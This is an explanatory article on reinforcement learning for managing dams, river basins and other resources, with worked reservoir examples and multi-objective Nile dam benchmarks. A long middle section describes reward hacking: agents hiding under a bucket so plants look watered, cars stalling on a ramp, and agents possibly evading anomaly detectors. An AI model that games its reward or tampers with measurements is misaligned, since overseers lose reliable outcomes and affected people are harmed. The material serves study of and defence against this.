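# Reinforcement learning for managing water, energy and ecosystems: applications and safety risks

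## Resource management as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. Its best-known successes are in games such as chess and Go. Since the 1990s engineers, and later ecologists, have proposed it for managing dams, storm drains, cooling plants, power grids, fisheries and nature reserves. Most of this work has been done in simulation, with a few trials on working equipment. In *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022), Chapman, Scoville and colleagues described RL-driven environmental decision-making as "still primarily a proposed, rather than implemented, idea".

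In all of these systems, a manager's decisions today change which options are available later. Water released from a dam in March cannot irrigate a field in July. A chiller's setting now determines how warm the building will be in an hour, and so how hard the chiller must work then. If a fishing quota is too high this year, fewer fish spawn and next year's quota has to be smaller. A controller that takes the best immediate result at every step can therefore do badly over a year, so the methods below are all designed to account for longer-term results.

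### The Markov decision process

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) treats the MDP as the common basis of RL and model predictive control, RL's main rival in control engineering. The agent is the program that makes the choices. The state s describes the system at one moment; for a reservoir, it might be the stored volume and the month. The action a is what the agent does, such as releasing a given volume. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each possible next state s′. The reward r(s, a) is the number that the agent receives after the step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward for each further step into the future.

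For a dam, the transition is mostly bookkeeping. Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi (2024), in *Fill-and-Spill*, model Folsom Reservoir in California with a monthly water balance:

storage next month = storage this month + inflow − evaporation − release − spill

The uncertainty comes mainly from the inflow. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. The designer therefore has to include in the state everything from the past that still matters. If this month's inflow depends on last winter's snow, the state must include information about that snow as well as the volume and the month.

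The agent's objective is the expected value of the discounted return, which adds up all the rewards from time t onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. A policy π is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Its value function gives the expected return from every starting state:

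Vπ(s) = E(Gₜ, given that sₜ = s and that π chooses the actions)

A related quantity, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Knowing Q exactly would solve the problem, since the best action in each state is the one with the highest Q.

Managers seldom know the exact state of the system they manage. A survey of a fish stock, for example, is only a noisy sample. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, therefore start from the partially observable MDP, which adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation in each state. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives similar examples from machinery, such as wear on a motor and build-up inside a pipe, which operators usually do not measure.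 Hidden changes like these often look like non-stationarity. As a pump loses efficiency, for instance, the same command moves less water than it used to. A common remedy is to let the policy act on a window of recent observations and actions, or to build it from a neural network with a memory.

### A reservoir with one unit of water

In a small example, a full reservoir holds one unit of water. The unit is worth 3 if the operator releases it now and 5 if the operator releases it next season, and the discount factor is 0.9. Between the two seasons, one more unit flows in with probability p. If the reservoir is still full then, the new water spills and earns nothing. The problem ends after the second season.

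Releasing now earns 3. With probability p the reservoir refills, and the new unit earns 5 next season, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 today, so the expected return from releasing now is 3 + 4.5p. Waiting earns 4.5 whether or not the reservoir refills. The operator should therefore release now when 3 + 4.5p > 4.5, or p > 1/3.

An operator who compared only the two prices would always wait, because 4.5 is more than 3. That comparison omits the value of the empty space, 4.5p, which makes the problem sequential. The threshold also depends on the discount factor, γ. It equals 1 − 3/(5γ), which is 0.4 without discounting (γ = 1) and falls to zero at γ = 0.6. If γ is below 0.6, the operator should release even if no inflow can come.

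Better observation also changes the best decision. Suppose that p is 0.7 after a snowy winter and 0.1 after a dry one, and that the two are equally common. Without a snow gauge, the operator must use the average p of 0.4, so they always release and can expect 4.8. With a gauge, the operator releases after snowy winters (expecting 6.15) and waits after dry ones (expecting 4.5), for an average of about 5.33. Including snow in the state therefore adds roughly half a unit to the expected value.

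All of this arithmetic needs p. Q-learning, one of the oldest RL algorithms, works without it. The program keeps a table with an estimate of Q for every state and action, and after each step it corrects the entry for the action that it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose α is 0.1, the estimate for releasing from a full reservoir is 4, and the table already holds the correct value of 5 for a full reservoir next season. The program releases water and earns 3, and the inflow refills the reservoir. The target is 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5, so the estimate rises to 4 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 4.35. If the inflow had failed, the target would have been 3 and the estimate would have dropped to 3.9. Over many seasons, the upward corrections occur with frequency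 p and the downward ones with frequency 1 − p. They balance when the estimate is 7.5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 4.5p, so the program arrives at the same value as before without using p in its updates.

Learning this way is slow. With α = 0.1, each correction closes on average a tenth of the remaining distance, so closing nine-tenths of it takes 22 corrections, or 22 years of releasing if the choice arises once a year. Even then, the estimate for releasing keeps fluctuating under the fixed learning rate, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. At p = 0.4 releasing is better than waiting by only 0.3, so the program would often prefer the wrong action. The convergence guarantees that Reiter and colleagues summarise require a learning rate that shrinks towards zero and, for a finite table, endless repetition of every action in every state. To keep trying different actions, the program usually takes a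 random one with some small probability, which practitioners call exploration.

A table is impossible once the state includes many continuous measurements. Deep RL replaces it with a neural network that estimates Q for states the program has never encountered. Q-learning still has to compare all the available actions, which is awkward for a gate that can open to any height. Policy gradient methods avoid this comparison by adjusting the policy's parameters directly. Many are "actor-critic" methods, in which one network, the actor, produces the action and another, the critic, estimates how good it is.

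### Fixed rules, dynamic programming and predictive control

Most reservoirs and fisheries already have a controller, often a fixed rule, that RL has to outperform. A reservoir's rule curve, for example, sets the highest permitted water level for each day of the year. The simplified curve that Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi use for Folsom reserves up to about 575 of the reservoir's 966 thousand acre-feet for flood water during the wet season. A rule like this is easy to inspect and enforce, but if it depends only on the calendar, it sets the same limit after a snowy winter as after a dry one.

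Stochastic dynamic programming computes the best policy from a known model by working backwards. In the one-unit reservoir, it starts with next season, where a full reservoir is worth 5 and an empty one is worth nothing, and uses those values to compare the two actions available now. The method is exact and, for small problems, hard to improve on. Its weakness is what the mathematician Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. If a planner divides the storage of one reservoir into 100 levels, there are 100 states to evaluate. Five connected reservoirs have 100⁵, or ten billion, and adding ten levels of snowpack would multiply that by ten. Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi note that planners therefore tend to leave useful information, such as snow depth, out of these programs. There is also a "curse of modelling", because the method needs an explicit model of every component.

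RL eases both problems to some degree. It can learn from sampled transitions instead of a table of probabilities, and it concentrates computation on the states that occur, usually a small fraction of all possible states. Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi cite a 2007 comparison on two South Korean reservoirs in which Q-learning outperformed two forms of stochastic dynamic programming, and they conclude from their own experiments that deep RL can overcome the curse of dimensionality. Those experiments covered only one reservoir with a monthly time step, which is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. *Nested algorithms for optimal reservoir operation* (2016) instead lists RL, along with the older methods, among the techniques that fail when there are too many state or decision variables.

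The third competitor, and probably the most serious one in engineering, is model predictive control (MPC). At each step, the controller measures the current state, uses an explicit model to plan actions over a limited horizon, carries out only the first, and plans again from the resulting state. Limits on water levels or temperatures are constraints in the planning problem, but the guarantee of staying within them is only as good as the model. The most common version plans with a single predicted future. If it assumed the more likely outcome in the one-unit reservoir, at p = 0.4 it would predict no inflow and wait, losing 0.3 in expected return. More elaborate versions plan for several possible inflows but need more computation.

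Reiter and colleagues see the strengths of MPC and RL as nearly complementary. MPC does its heavy computing during operation, handles limits well and adapts when its model changes. RL does its heavy computing beforehand, so it can act quickly. It can use almost any kind of measurement as input, but it needs retraining when the system changes and performs poorly in conditions unlike those it was trained in. Limits are also harder to enforce on a learned policy, even though a constrained MDP can specify them separately from the reward. Reiter and colleagues warn that this comparison is simplified, and much current research combines the two methods.

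### Simulators, logs and live systems

An RL agent needs experience, and a simulator is usually the easiest way to get it. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues say deep RL needs thousands to millions of time steps, which rules out learning from scratch on a system that changes once a season. Ecologists and hydrologists already use simulators to compare policies. But a policy learned in a simulator can perform worse on the real system, a loss called the simulation-to-reality gap. If the simulated inflow arrives with probability 0.5, the agent learns to release and its estimated return is 5.25. On a river where the true probability is 0.2, the same policy earns 3.9, less than the 4.5 from waiting, and the training results would not reveal the mistake.

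One protection is to train for a range of possible systems and maximise the worst result among them. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a robust MDP. When p could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5, releasing yields 3.9 in the worst case, and the robust choice is to wait. If p is actually 0.5, however, waiting yields 0.75 less than releasing. This approach also protects only against errors that the designer included in the range.

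Many systems have no good simulator. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues say that a data centre's cooling plant, for example, is too complex to model properly. But such a plant has years of operating records, and offline RL learns a policy from these without trying anything new during training. The records show only what earlier operators chose to do. If they always waited in the first season, the log contains no example of an early release, and Q-learning has no data from which to correct that entry in its table (an engineer could still count the spills, estimate p and build a model). Competent operators also rarely let accidents happen, so a log may contain very little data on the conditions in which a bad action would do the most damage.

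Learning on the live system removes doubts about realism, but every experiment then affects the real system. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez regard exploration and safety as conflicting aims. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that there is often only one plant to learn from, and that a time step can last from an hour to several months. They outline a compromise in which the agent trains on the old controller's logs, runs for a while, and then trains again on the data it produced. The system's owner usually requires a minimum level of performance before the first run, so it matters how accurately the agent's performance can be predicted from the logs.

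### Errors outside a game

A game-playing program can lose a million games during training and start each new one from the same position, but a manager cannot refill a reservoir that a policy emptied before a drought, and a collapsed fish stock may take many years to recover, if it recovers at all. Feedback is also slow, so a policy may repeat a mistake for several seasons before a low catch or a dry summer exposes it. Somebody also has to decide which effects the reward for managing a river basin or fishery should include, whereas the rules of chess define winning. Chapman and colleagues ask who should answer for a policy that benefits one resource user at another's expense when the reward does not show it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Sociohydrology*, Roy, Srivastava and Zhang (2024) trained an agent on a simulated area near Omaha, Nebraska, and rewarded it only for reducing runoff. It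 converted 717 of the 718 farmland cells into wetland. The reward ignored the cost to farmers, and Roy and colleagues suggest adding constraints and conversion costs. The reward in the one-unit reservoir example can hide a similar harm because it treats spilled water as merely worthless. If each spill caused flood damage of 5 downstream the next season, the operator should release water whenever p exceeds 1/6. An agent trained on the original reward would still wait at any p up to 1/3, earning the highest return that its reward allows while people below the dam suffered the flood damage.

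## Test environments in which the reward is deliberately wrong

The reservoir agent that ignored flood damage had learned correctly from a faulty reward, so a better algorithm would not have fixed the problem. Reward misspecification is a difference between the reward as written and what the designers want. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez accordingly include a correct objective in their definition of safe RL. Misspecification is hard to study on a working dam or power plant because nobody has written down the correct reward. Researchers have therefore built artificial tasks with two rewards. The agent learns from a faulty one, and the researchers score the result with a correct one that the agent never receives.

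### Tomatoes that only look watered

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early set of such tasks. Each takes place on a grid of at most ten by ten cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time for up to 100 steps. In the tomato task, the agent waters a plant by walking onto its cell, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent's reward depends on how many plants look watered. One cell holds a bucket. While the agent stands there, the bucket covers its head and all the plants look watered, although none has changed. A hidden score, called the performance function, counts only the plants that are actually watered.

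To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose there are ten plants and the agent earns one point per step for each plant that looks wet. An agent that waters diligently keeps eight plants wet, so over 100 steps it earns 800 points, and its hidden score is also 800. Another agent starts with eight wet plants but spends the whole episode under the bucket, where all ten look wet, and earns 1,000 points. Each of its wet plants has a 3% chance of drying out at each step, so its expected hidden score is only about 246, and by the end probably none of its plants are wet. Better watering could not reverse the ranking, because even an agent that kept all ten plants wet would earn only 1,000 points.

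The incentive is larger still in the published code, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*. That garden has 13 tomato plants, eight of them wet at the start, and each wet plant earns 0.02 per step, so honest watering can earn at most 0.26. From the bucket cell, all 28 open cells look like watered tomatoes, including the bare ground, and the reward is 0.56. (The chance of drying out is also 5% in the code, not 3%.)

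Leike and colleagues trained two deep RL algorithms that were recent at the time, an actor-critic method called A2C and a descendant of Q-learning called Rainbow. Each trained for a million steps from 20 random starting points, and the researchers discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. As they had expected, both algorithms learned to collect a high reward from the bucket while scoring poorly on the hidden measure. Q-learning, for example, corrects its estimates using the reward it receives, regardless of whether that reward reflects the actual condition of the plants.

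The test is arguably unfair, because the agent cannot know that the special cell is a bucket and not, say, a switch for a sprinkler that waters the whole garden. This is a good defence of the algorithm, but the tomatoes still go unwatered. Leike and colleagues accept that the task seems impossible for an agent that has only its reward to go on, but they expect designers to specify rewards wrongly in real, safety-critical systems. They also point out that a faulty reward does not correct itself. An agent that copes badly with a changed environment loses reward and so has a reason to improve, whereas an agent under the bucket loses no reward.

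In another task from the same set, an agent is supposed to sail a boat clockwise around a track, and it earns a reward whenever it enters an arrow cell in the clockwise direction. Moving back and forth over one arrow earns as much as sailing a full lap. Every measurement in this task is accurate and only the reward formula is wrong, so a designer could fix the task by rewriting the formula. The tomato task needs a measurement that the agent cannot influence, because the count comes from the agent's own view. A building controller that can blow cold air directly over a thermostat could tamper with its measurements in a similar way. Sensors in a cooling plant can also drift on their own, as a later section describes.

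### Three kinds of wrong reward

The gridworlds showed that an agent can exploit a wrong reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) asked whether more capable agents do this more. Their four simulators covered road traffic with a few self-driving cars, an epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas, the blood glucose of a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine wrong, or "proxy", rewards for these simulators and sorted them into three kinds.

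Misweighting means that the reward includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. Suppose the operators of a hydropower dam assign a loss of 10 to each hour in which a falling river strands fish. If the reward assigns a loss of only 2, then cutting the release for an hour, which strands fish but saves water worth 5, scores +3 when it should score −5. Choosing such weights is a large part of designing heating controllers, which are covered in a section below.

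An ontological error replaces the quantity that matters with a different one meant to capture the same idea. For example, the managers of a wildlife reserve may want poachers to kill fewer animals but reward a patrol-planning agent for each snare that rangers remove. The agent can then earn a high reward by repeatedly sending rangers where snares are plentiful and easy to find, even if poachers are killing more animals elsewhere.

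A reward with an error of scope measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. If a city penalises high water only at the junctions where it has gauges, an agent controlling the storm drains can hold the water back in streets without gauges. In Pan and colleagues' own example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways pushes congestion onto local roads.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still uses this classification and places the tomato task under scope. The fit seems loose because Pan and colleagues' categories describe rewards that measure the wrong thing or too little of it, while the bucket makes the measurement itself false, and only when the agent goes to it. The distinction matters to a plant operator because adding gauges would fix an error of scope but would do little if the controller could distort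 the new gauges as well.

### Nine rewards and more capable agents

Pan and colleagues trained agents on each wrong reward and scored them on the true one. Their main measure of capability was the size of the neural networks, which they varied by two to four orders of magnitude. In five of the nine cases, true reward fell as capability rose, and in four of those it dropped suddenly.

| Simulator | What was wrong with the reward | Kind | True reward fell | Sudden drop |
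|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Weight on health too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost missing | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
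| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The clearest sudden drop came when the agent was rewarded for average speed. It controlled cars on a ramp that joins a highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. Because there were far more cars on the highway than on the ramp, the average speed went up, but commuting time rose sharply for the people stuck on the ramp. Pan and colleagues call this kind of change in behaviour a phase transition. It is a problem for pilot projects, because results from a small controller would give little warning of what a larger one will do.

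They tested three other forms of capability, each in one simulator. Rounding the agent's actions less coarsely lowered the true reward in traffic, and more testing for infection lowered it slightly in the epidemic, although the proxy reward stayed about the same in both. The equivalents in a plant are finer valve control and better sensors, which an engineer would normally welcome. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, under a misweighted reward that had done no harm when the networks were made larger. The count of five in nine therefore depends on how one measures capability.

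A wrong reward can also be harmless. In Riverraid, where the proxy reward included an extra penalty for shooting, larger agents flew better and survived longer, so they also earned a higher true reward. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, which earned them a high proxy reward for surviving without shooting.

The blood glucose case depends on whose objective counts as the true one. Pan and colleagues considered a patient who cannot afford much treatment, so their true reward was cost, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Larger agents reduced the health risk but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reversed the roles, with health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritized saving money. Agents trained on that proxy did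 far worse on health than the ordinary treatment policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues also confirmed reward hacking in the traffic, epidemic and tomato tasks, and they offer an explanation for why sensible designers choose bad rewards. The proxy and the true reward are correlated under the ordinary behaviour that designers have in mind. When people drive normally, for instance, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. Training then leads the agent to situations that ordinary behaviour almost never produces, such as a car parked permanently on a ramp, where the correlation no longer holds. An engineer could therefore check a proposed reward against years of operating records, find excellent agreement, and still have a reward that an agent can exploit. More troublingly, Pan and colleagues had found that most of their proxies remained positively correlated with the true reward even under the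 trained agents.

More recent work has found the same failures. *Robust Optimization* describes an agent that stays where the reading is false and does little to water the tomatoes. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), an agent trained on the epidemic reward without political cost keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) reran the tomato task with a standard variant of Q-learning, and the agent still learned to use the bucket.

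### What a built-in error can establish

These experiments are good evidence that reward hacking happens without malice or malfunction, and that it can get worse as agents improve. They don't show how often it happens in operating facilities. Pan and colleagues chose their nine rewards to be wrong, so five in nine is not an estimate of how many real rewards would fail. The gridworlds are even further from practice, because their designers put the bucket near the plants.

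In a real plant, how often an agent exploits a wrong reward would depend on how wrong the reward is, whether the equipment offers an easy way to exploit the error, and whether the agent finds it during training. It would also depend on whether the operator has an independent measurement, which would correspond to the hidden score in the test environments. A good result on the test tasks is also weak evidence that an agent is safe. Leike and colleagues warn that a test suite "can only point out the presence of a problem ...".

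### Comparing an agent with a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues proposed anomaly detection as a defence. The operator starts with a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not excellent. A detector then runs a new policy and measures, at each step, how differently the trusted policy would have acted. A large difference suggests reward hacking. The researchers tested three detectors on 74 policies from the traffic and epidemic simulators. One of the researchers had labelled 38 of these policies problematic based on their true reward.

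Pan and colleagues mainly measured the probability that a detector gives a random problematic policy a higher anomaly score than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Results ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. On the epidemic task, one detector scored 45% and another 88%, and an operator without labelled examples could not have known which to use. A deeper weakness is that the method measures how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not how harmful it is, and a much better policy would also differ. Pan and colleagues add that if designers train an agent to satisfy the detector, the detector has to withstand the agent's attempts to get around it.

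Laidlaw and colleagues build the comparison into training. Their agent maximises

return under the proxy reward − λ × √χ²

where χ² measures how far the agent's pattern of visits to states, and of actions taken there, departs from that of the trusted policy. They set λ = σ√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the same policy. With r = 0.8 the weight λ is 0.6σ, and with r = 0.95 it is about 0.31σ, so a better proxy allows the agent to depart further. They prove that if the penalised return exceeds the trusted policy's own proxy return, the true return has improved as well.

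The usual form of this idea, common in chatbot training, compares only the actions chosen in each state, which is a poor safeguard when small differences accumulate. A policy that releases 2% more water each day than the trusted rule looks almost identical on any given day, but it may empty the reservoir by the end of the summer. The experiments support this reasoning. The table shows the best result for each type of penalty, measured as the median true reward from five runs (higher is better).

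| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy reward alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty on visits prevented the collapse in all four tasks. It also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and blood glucose, but only about a fifth in the epidemic. Staying close to a mediocre policy can sacrifice much of the possible improvement when the best policy is very different. The method also needs a reasonable policy to start from, which most dams and power plants have. It is harder to obtain r, because calculating a correlation with the true reward requires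 measuring the true reward at least some of the time. The results in the table come from the best of several penalty weights, and an operator would have to choose a weight with much less information.

### Better evidence about the reward

Opryshko and colleagues filter the agent's experience instead of relying on a trusted policy. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, their program trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It then estimates how well each copy would do, judged by what the agent has learned to value so far, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it gets the lower estimate. In the tomato task, an agent with this filter performed about as well as one trained on the true reward, averaged over ten runs.

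The conditions were favourable, however. The agent first learned in a garden with no bucket, so its early estimates were based on accurate rewards. The researchers also gave the filter a model of the garden without the bucket's illusion. To match these conditions, a water company would need records from a period when its sensors were known to be accurate, and a simulator that false readings cannot affect. Each check also requires extra computation. The theoretical guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. If they can be wrong by up to ε, the filter may accept an update that lowers the true return by as much as 2ε.

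Another option is to learn the reward from people, who demonstrate the task or rate and compare examples of behaviour. A program then fits a reward function to this feedback. Leike and colleagues saw this as a general way to deal with misspecified rewards, but they expected it to need too much human feedback and to go wrong wherever feedback was scarce. People would also approve of a dry garden if they saw it through the same bucket, which makes every plant look watered.

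To measure how badly a learned reward can fail, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot on a small reward model fitted to human preferences and scored it with a larger, more reliable one. Without any penalty for departing from the original chatbot, the score fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best penalty, it rose slightly, to 16.94. The larger model was also only a stand-in for the true reward, so an agent could exploit it too with enough training. Learning a reward from people therefore replaces errors in a formula with errors in a fitted model, which may be smaller but are harder to inspect.

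*Repairing Reward Functions* uses human feedback to correct a reward that designers have already written. Such feedback is most useful when the agent cannot tamper with its source. Leike and colleagues describe theoretical work from 2017 in which an agent learns about the reward in a state from several sources, including observations made from other states, so that it can recognise and discard a false reading. In the garden, a fixed camera that the bucket does not cover would provide such observations. A plant operator could use a separately maintained meter or an occasional inspection, provided that the results count towards the reward often enough to outweigh what the agent gains from the false reading.

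## Dams and river basins

The true reward is harder to write down for a dam than for a tomato garden, because people along a river want different things from the same water, and serving one group well often means serving another worse. Residents downstream want empty space behind the dam before a storm, while farmers and cities want the reservoir full before summer. A power company wants to send water through its turbines when electricity is expensive, and fish need some flow in every season. The most feared outcomes, such as a major flood or a failed water supply, may occur only once or twice a century.

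### Storage, season and release

In the reservoir MDP described earlier, the state is the storage and the season, the action is a release, and a water balance gives the next storage. The agent chooses a release before the inflow is known, so the volume that leaves the reservoir can differ from the chosen amount. Suppose a reservoir with room for 100 units holds 90, and the agent chooses to release 10. If 35 units flow in, 115 would remain after the release, so 15 spill over the dam and 25 leave in total. In a drought, the reservoir may run dry before the chosen amount has been released. Monthly time steps are adequate for planning irrigation but too long for managing floods, which can rise and pass within days.

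*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) includes a ready-made dam task in which the agent decides each day how much water to release. The agent observes the water level, a moving average of past demand, and the date, encoded as a position on a circle so that 31 December is next to 1 January. The reward has separate terms for meeting the day's demand, avoiding overflow and avoiding shortage. Two further penalties discourage physically impossible releases and releases above the day's demand.

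The agent observes neither the inflow nor a weather forecast, so it cannot react to a particular storm until the water level starts to rise. The penalty for releasing more than the demand also discourages it from lowering the level before a flood, which is how operators make room for the water. Whether the agent does so anyway depends on the size of this penalty relative to the one for overflow.

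Salaorni and colleagues trained an agent to control water releases using PPO, an actor-critic method that limits how far the policy can change in one update. Over 13 one-year test episodes, it earned a higher average return than four simple rules and avoided overflows much better. The rules were to release a random amount, the middle of the permitted range, the maximum, or a moving average of past demand. No competent operator would rely on the first three, and the fourth ignores the water level, so the test is weak evidence that RL would beat a well-designed rule curve.

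### From dynamic programming to recorded data

Planners have applied stochastic dynamic programming to reservoirs since the 1960s, but the number of states usually limits the method to two or three reservoirs. Q-learning is slow partly because it uses each experience for one small correction and then discards it. Fitted Q-iteration, developed in the 2000s, keeps all the experience and reuses it.

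The method learns from a fixed list of transitions, each containing a state, a release, the reward and the next state, so it needs no new releases from the dam. A regression program first learns to predict the immediate reward from the state and the release. For every transition, the method then calculates a new target, which is the reward plus γ times the best value that the program predicts for the next state. The program fits these targets, and the cycle repeats. Its predictions cover two steps after the second round, three after the third, and so on.

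Castelletti, Galelli and colleagues (2010), in *Tree-based reinforcement learning for optimal water reservoir operation*, applied this method to Lake Como in northern Italy. Their regression used decision trees, which group similar states, so the method could work with far fewer storage levels than dynamic programming needs. They combined historical observations with simulations because historical observations include only the releases that past operators chose.

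### Several aims and no single best policy

The usual way to handle several aims is to train on a weighted sum of their rewards. Multi-objective RL instead keeps a separate number for each aim, so the reward and the value of a policy are both vectors. Two vectors cannot always be ranked, but one policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The table gives invented scores for three release policies.

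| Release policy | Irrigation demand met | Years without a flood, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the reservoir high | 95% | 80 |
| Keep the reservoir low | 75% | 96 |
| Release the same amount every day | 70% | 90 |

Keeping the reservoir low is better than the constant release for both farmers and people in the flood plain, so it dominates the constant release on these two aims. Neither of the other two policies dominates the other, so together they form the Pareto set. Choosing between them requires a judgement about how much flooding to accept in exchange for more irrigation.

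A weighted sum hides that judgement in its weights. With equal weights, the high reservoir scores 87.5 and the low one 85.5. If the weight on irrigation falls to 0.4, the scores become 86 and 87.6 and the ranking reverses. Equal weights also express a judgement, because they treat one percentage point of irrigation demand as worth one flood-free year per century. Measuring floods by their damage instead of counting them would change that trade-off. An engineer who picks the weights is therefore making a political choice, and a later section on protected areas discusses who is entitled to make it.

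A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose an engineer improves the constant release until it meets 85% of demand and avoids floods in 87 years out of 100. No policy dominates it any longer, and both groups might accept it. Yet no weights would select it, because averaging the results of the other two policies gives 85% of demand and 88 years without floods, which is slightly better. The convex hull is the set of policies that some positive weights would select, and it can be much smaller than the Pareto set.

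Training a separate policy for each combination of weights on the objectives takes a lot of computation. Pianosi and Castelletti, in *Tree-based fitted Q-iteration for multi-objective Markov decision processes in water resource management*, describe a version of fitted Q-iteration that covers the whole range of weights in one training run. On a test problem, it needed less computation than separate runs for more than five combinations of weights. On the Hoa Binh reservoir in Vietnam, its policies were about as efficient as those from separate runs.

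Researchers often compare whole sets of policies by their hypervolume, which is the size of the region between a set and a reference point with a poor score on every aim. With a reference of 60% and 70 years, the high and low reservoirs together have a hypervolume of 590, and adding the improved compromise increases it to 660. *Reinforcement Learning of Multi Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies* (2025) reports that at Lake Como, policies that used forecasts from a few days to a season ahead had an 18% larger hypervolume for flood and drought aims than policies without forecasts. They also improved by 6% on an earlier two-step method. Better information from the snow gauge was similarly valuable in the one-unit reservoir, even though the dam was the same.

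### Four dams on the Nile

Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, turned the dispute over the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam into a simulated benchmark. Ethiopia built the dam to expand its electricity supply, and Egypt fears that it will reduce the flow on which Egyptian farms and the High Aswan Dam depend. Sudan lies between the two countries and has large irrigation schemes.

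The agent controls both of those dams and two in Sudan, Roseires and Sennar. Each month for 20 years it decides what percentage of the water to release from each dam, so an episode has 240 steps. It observes the four storages and the month. The reward has four parts:

- Egypt's irrigation deficit
- Sudan's irrigation deficit
- whether the High Aswan reservoir stays above the minimum level for generating power
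- hydropower from the Ethiopian dam

Osika and colleagues tested three general multi-objective RL algorithms. GPI-LS learns policies for different sets of weights on the objectives and concentrates on the weights with the largest estimated room for improvement. PCN trains one network to reproduce its best past episodes, so a user can request a particular combination of results. CAPQL adds a concave term to the weighted reward, which helps it find policies that a plain weighted sum would miss.

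The specialised method in the comparison was evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search (EMODPS). It represents a release policy as a flexible formula with adjustable parameters, simulates the river under that policy, and scores the policy on each objective. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the policies that no other policy dominates, changes and recombines their parameters to create new policies, and simulates those. EMODPS does not estimate the value of a state. The table shows averages over five runs.

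| Algorithm | Hypervolume (millions) | Share of EMODPS | Policies in the final set | Sparsity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMODPS | 221 | 100% | 327 | 3.95 |
| GPI-LS | 150 | 68% | 41 | 150.64 |
| PCN | 22.6 | 10% | 51 | 7.75 |
| CAPQL | 2.03 | 1% | 9 | 7.72 |

(Osika and colleagues put CAPQL at 10–11% in their text, but their own hypervolumes give 1%.)

EMODPS clearly performed best, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret because hypervolume multiplies the four aims together. A single policy that fell 9% short on each aim, measured from the reference point, would have a hypervolume of about 68%. The number and spacing of the policies may matter more to negotiators. GPI-LS covered a wide range of trade-offs but with large gaps, while PCN and CAPQL found policies in only a small part of the range. PCN's and GPI-LS's policies also varied from run to run, which Osika and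 colleagues regard as a sign of poor exploration.

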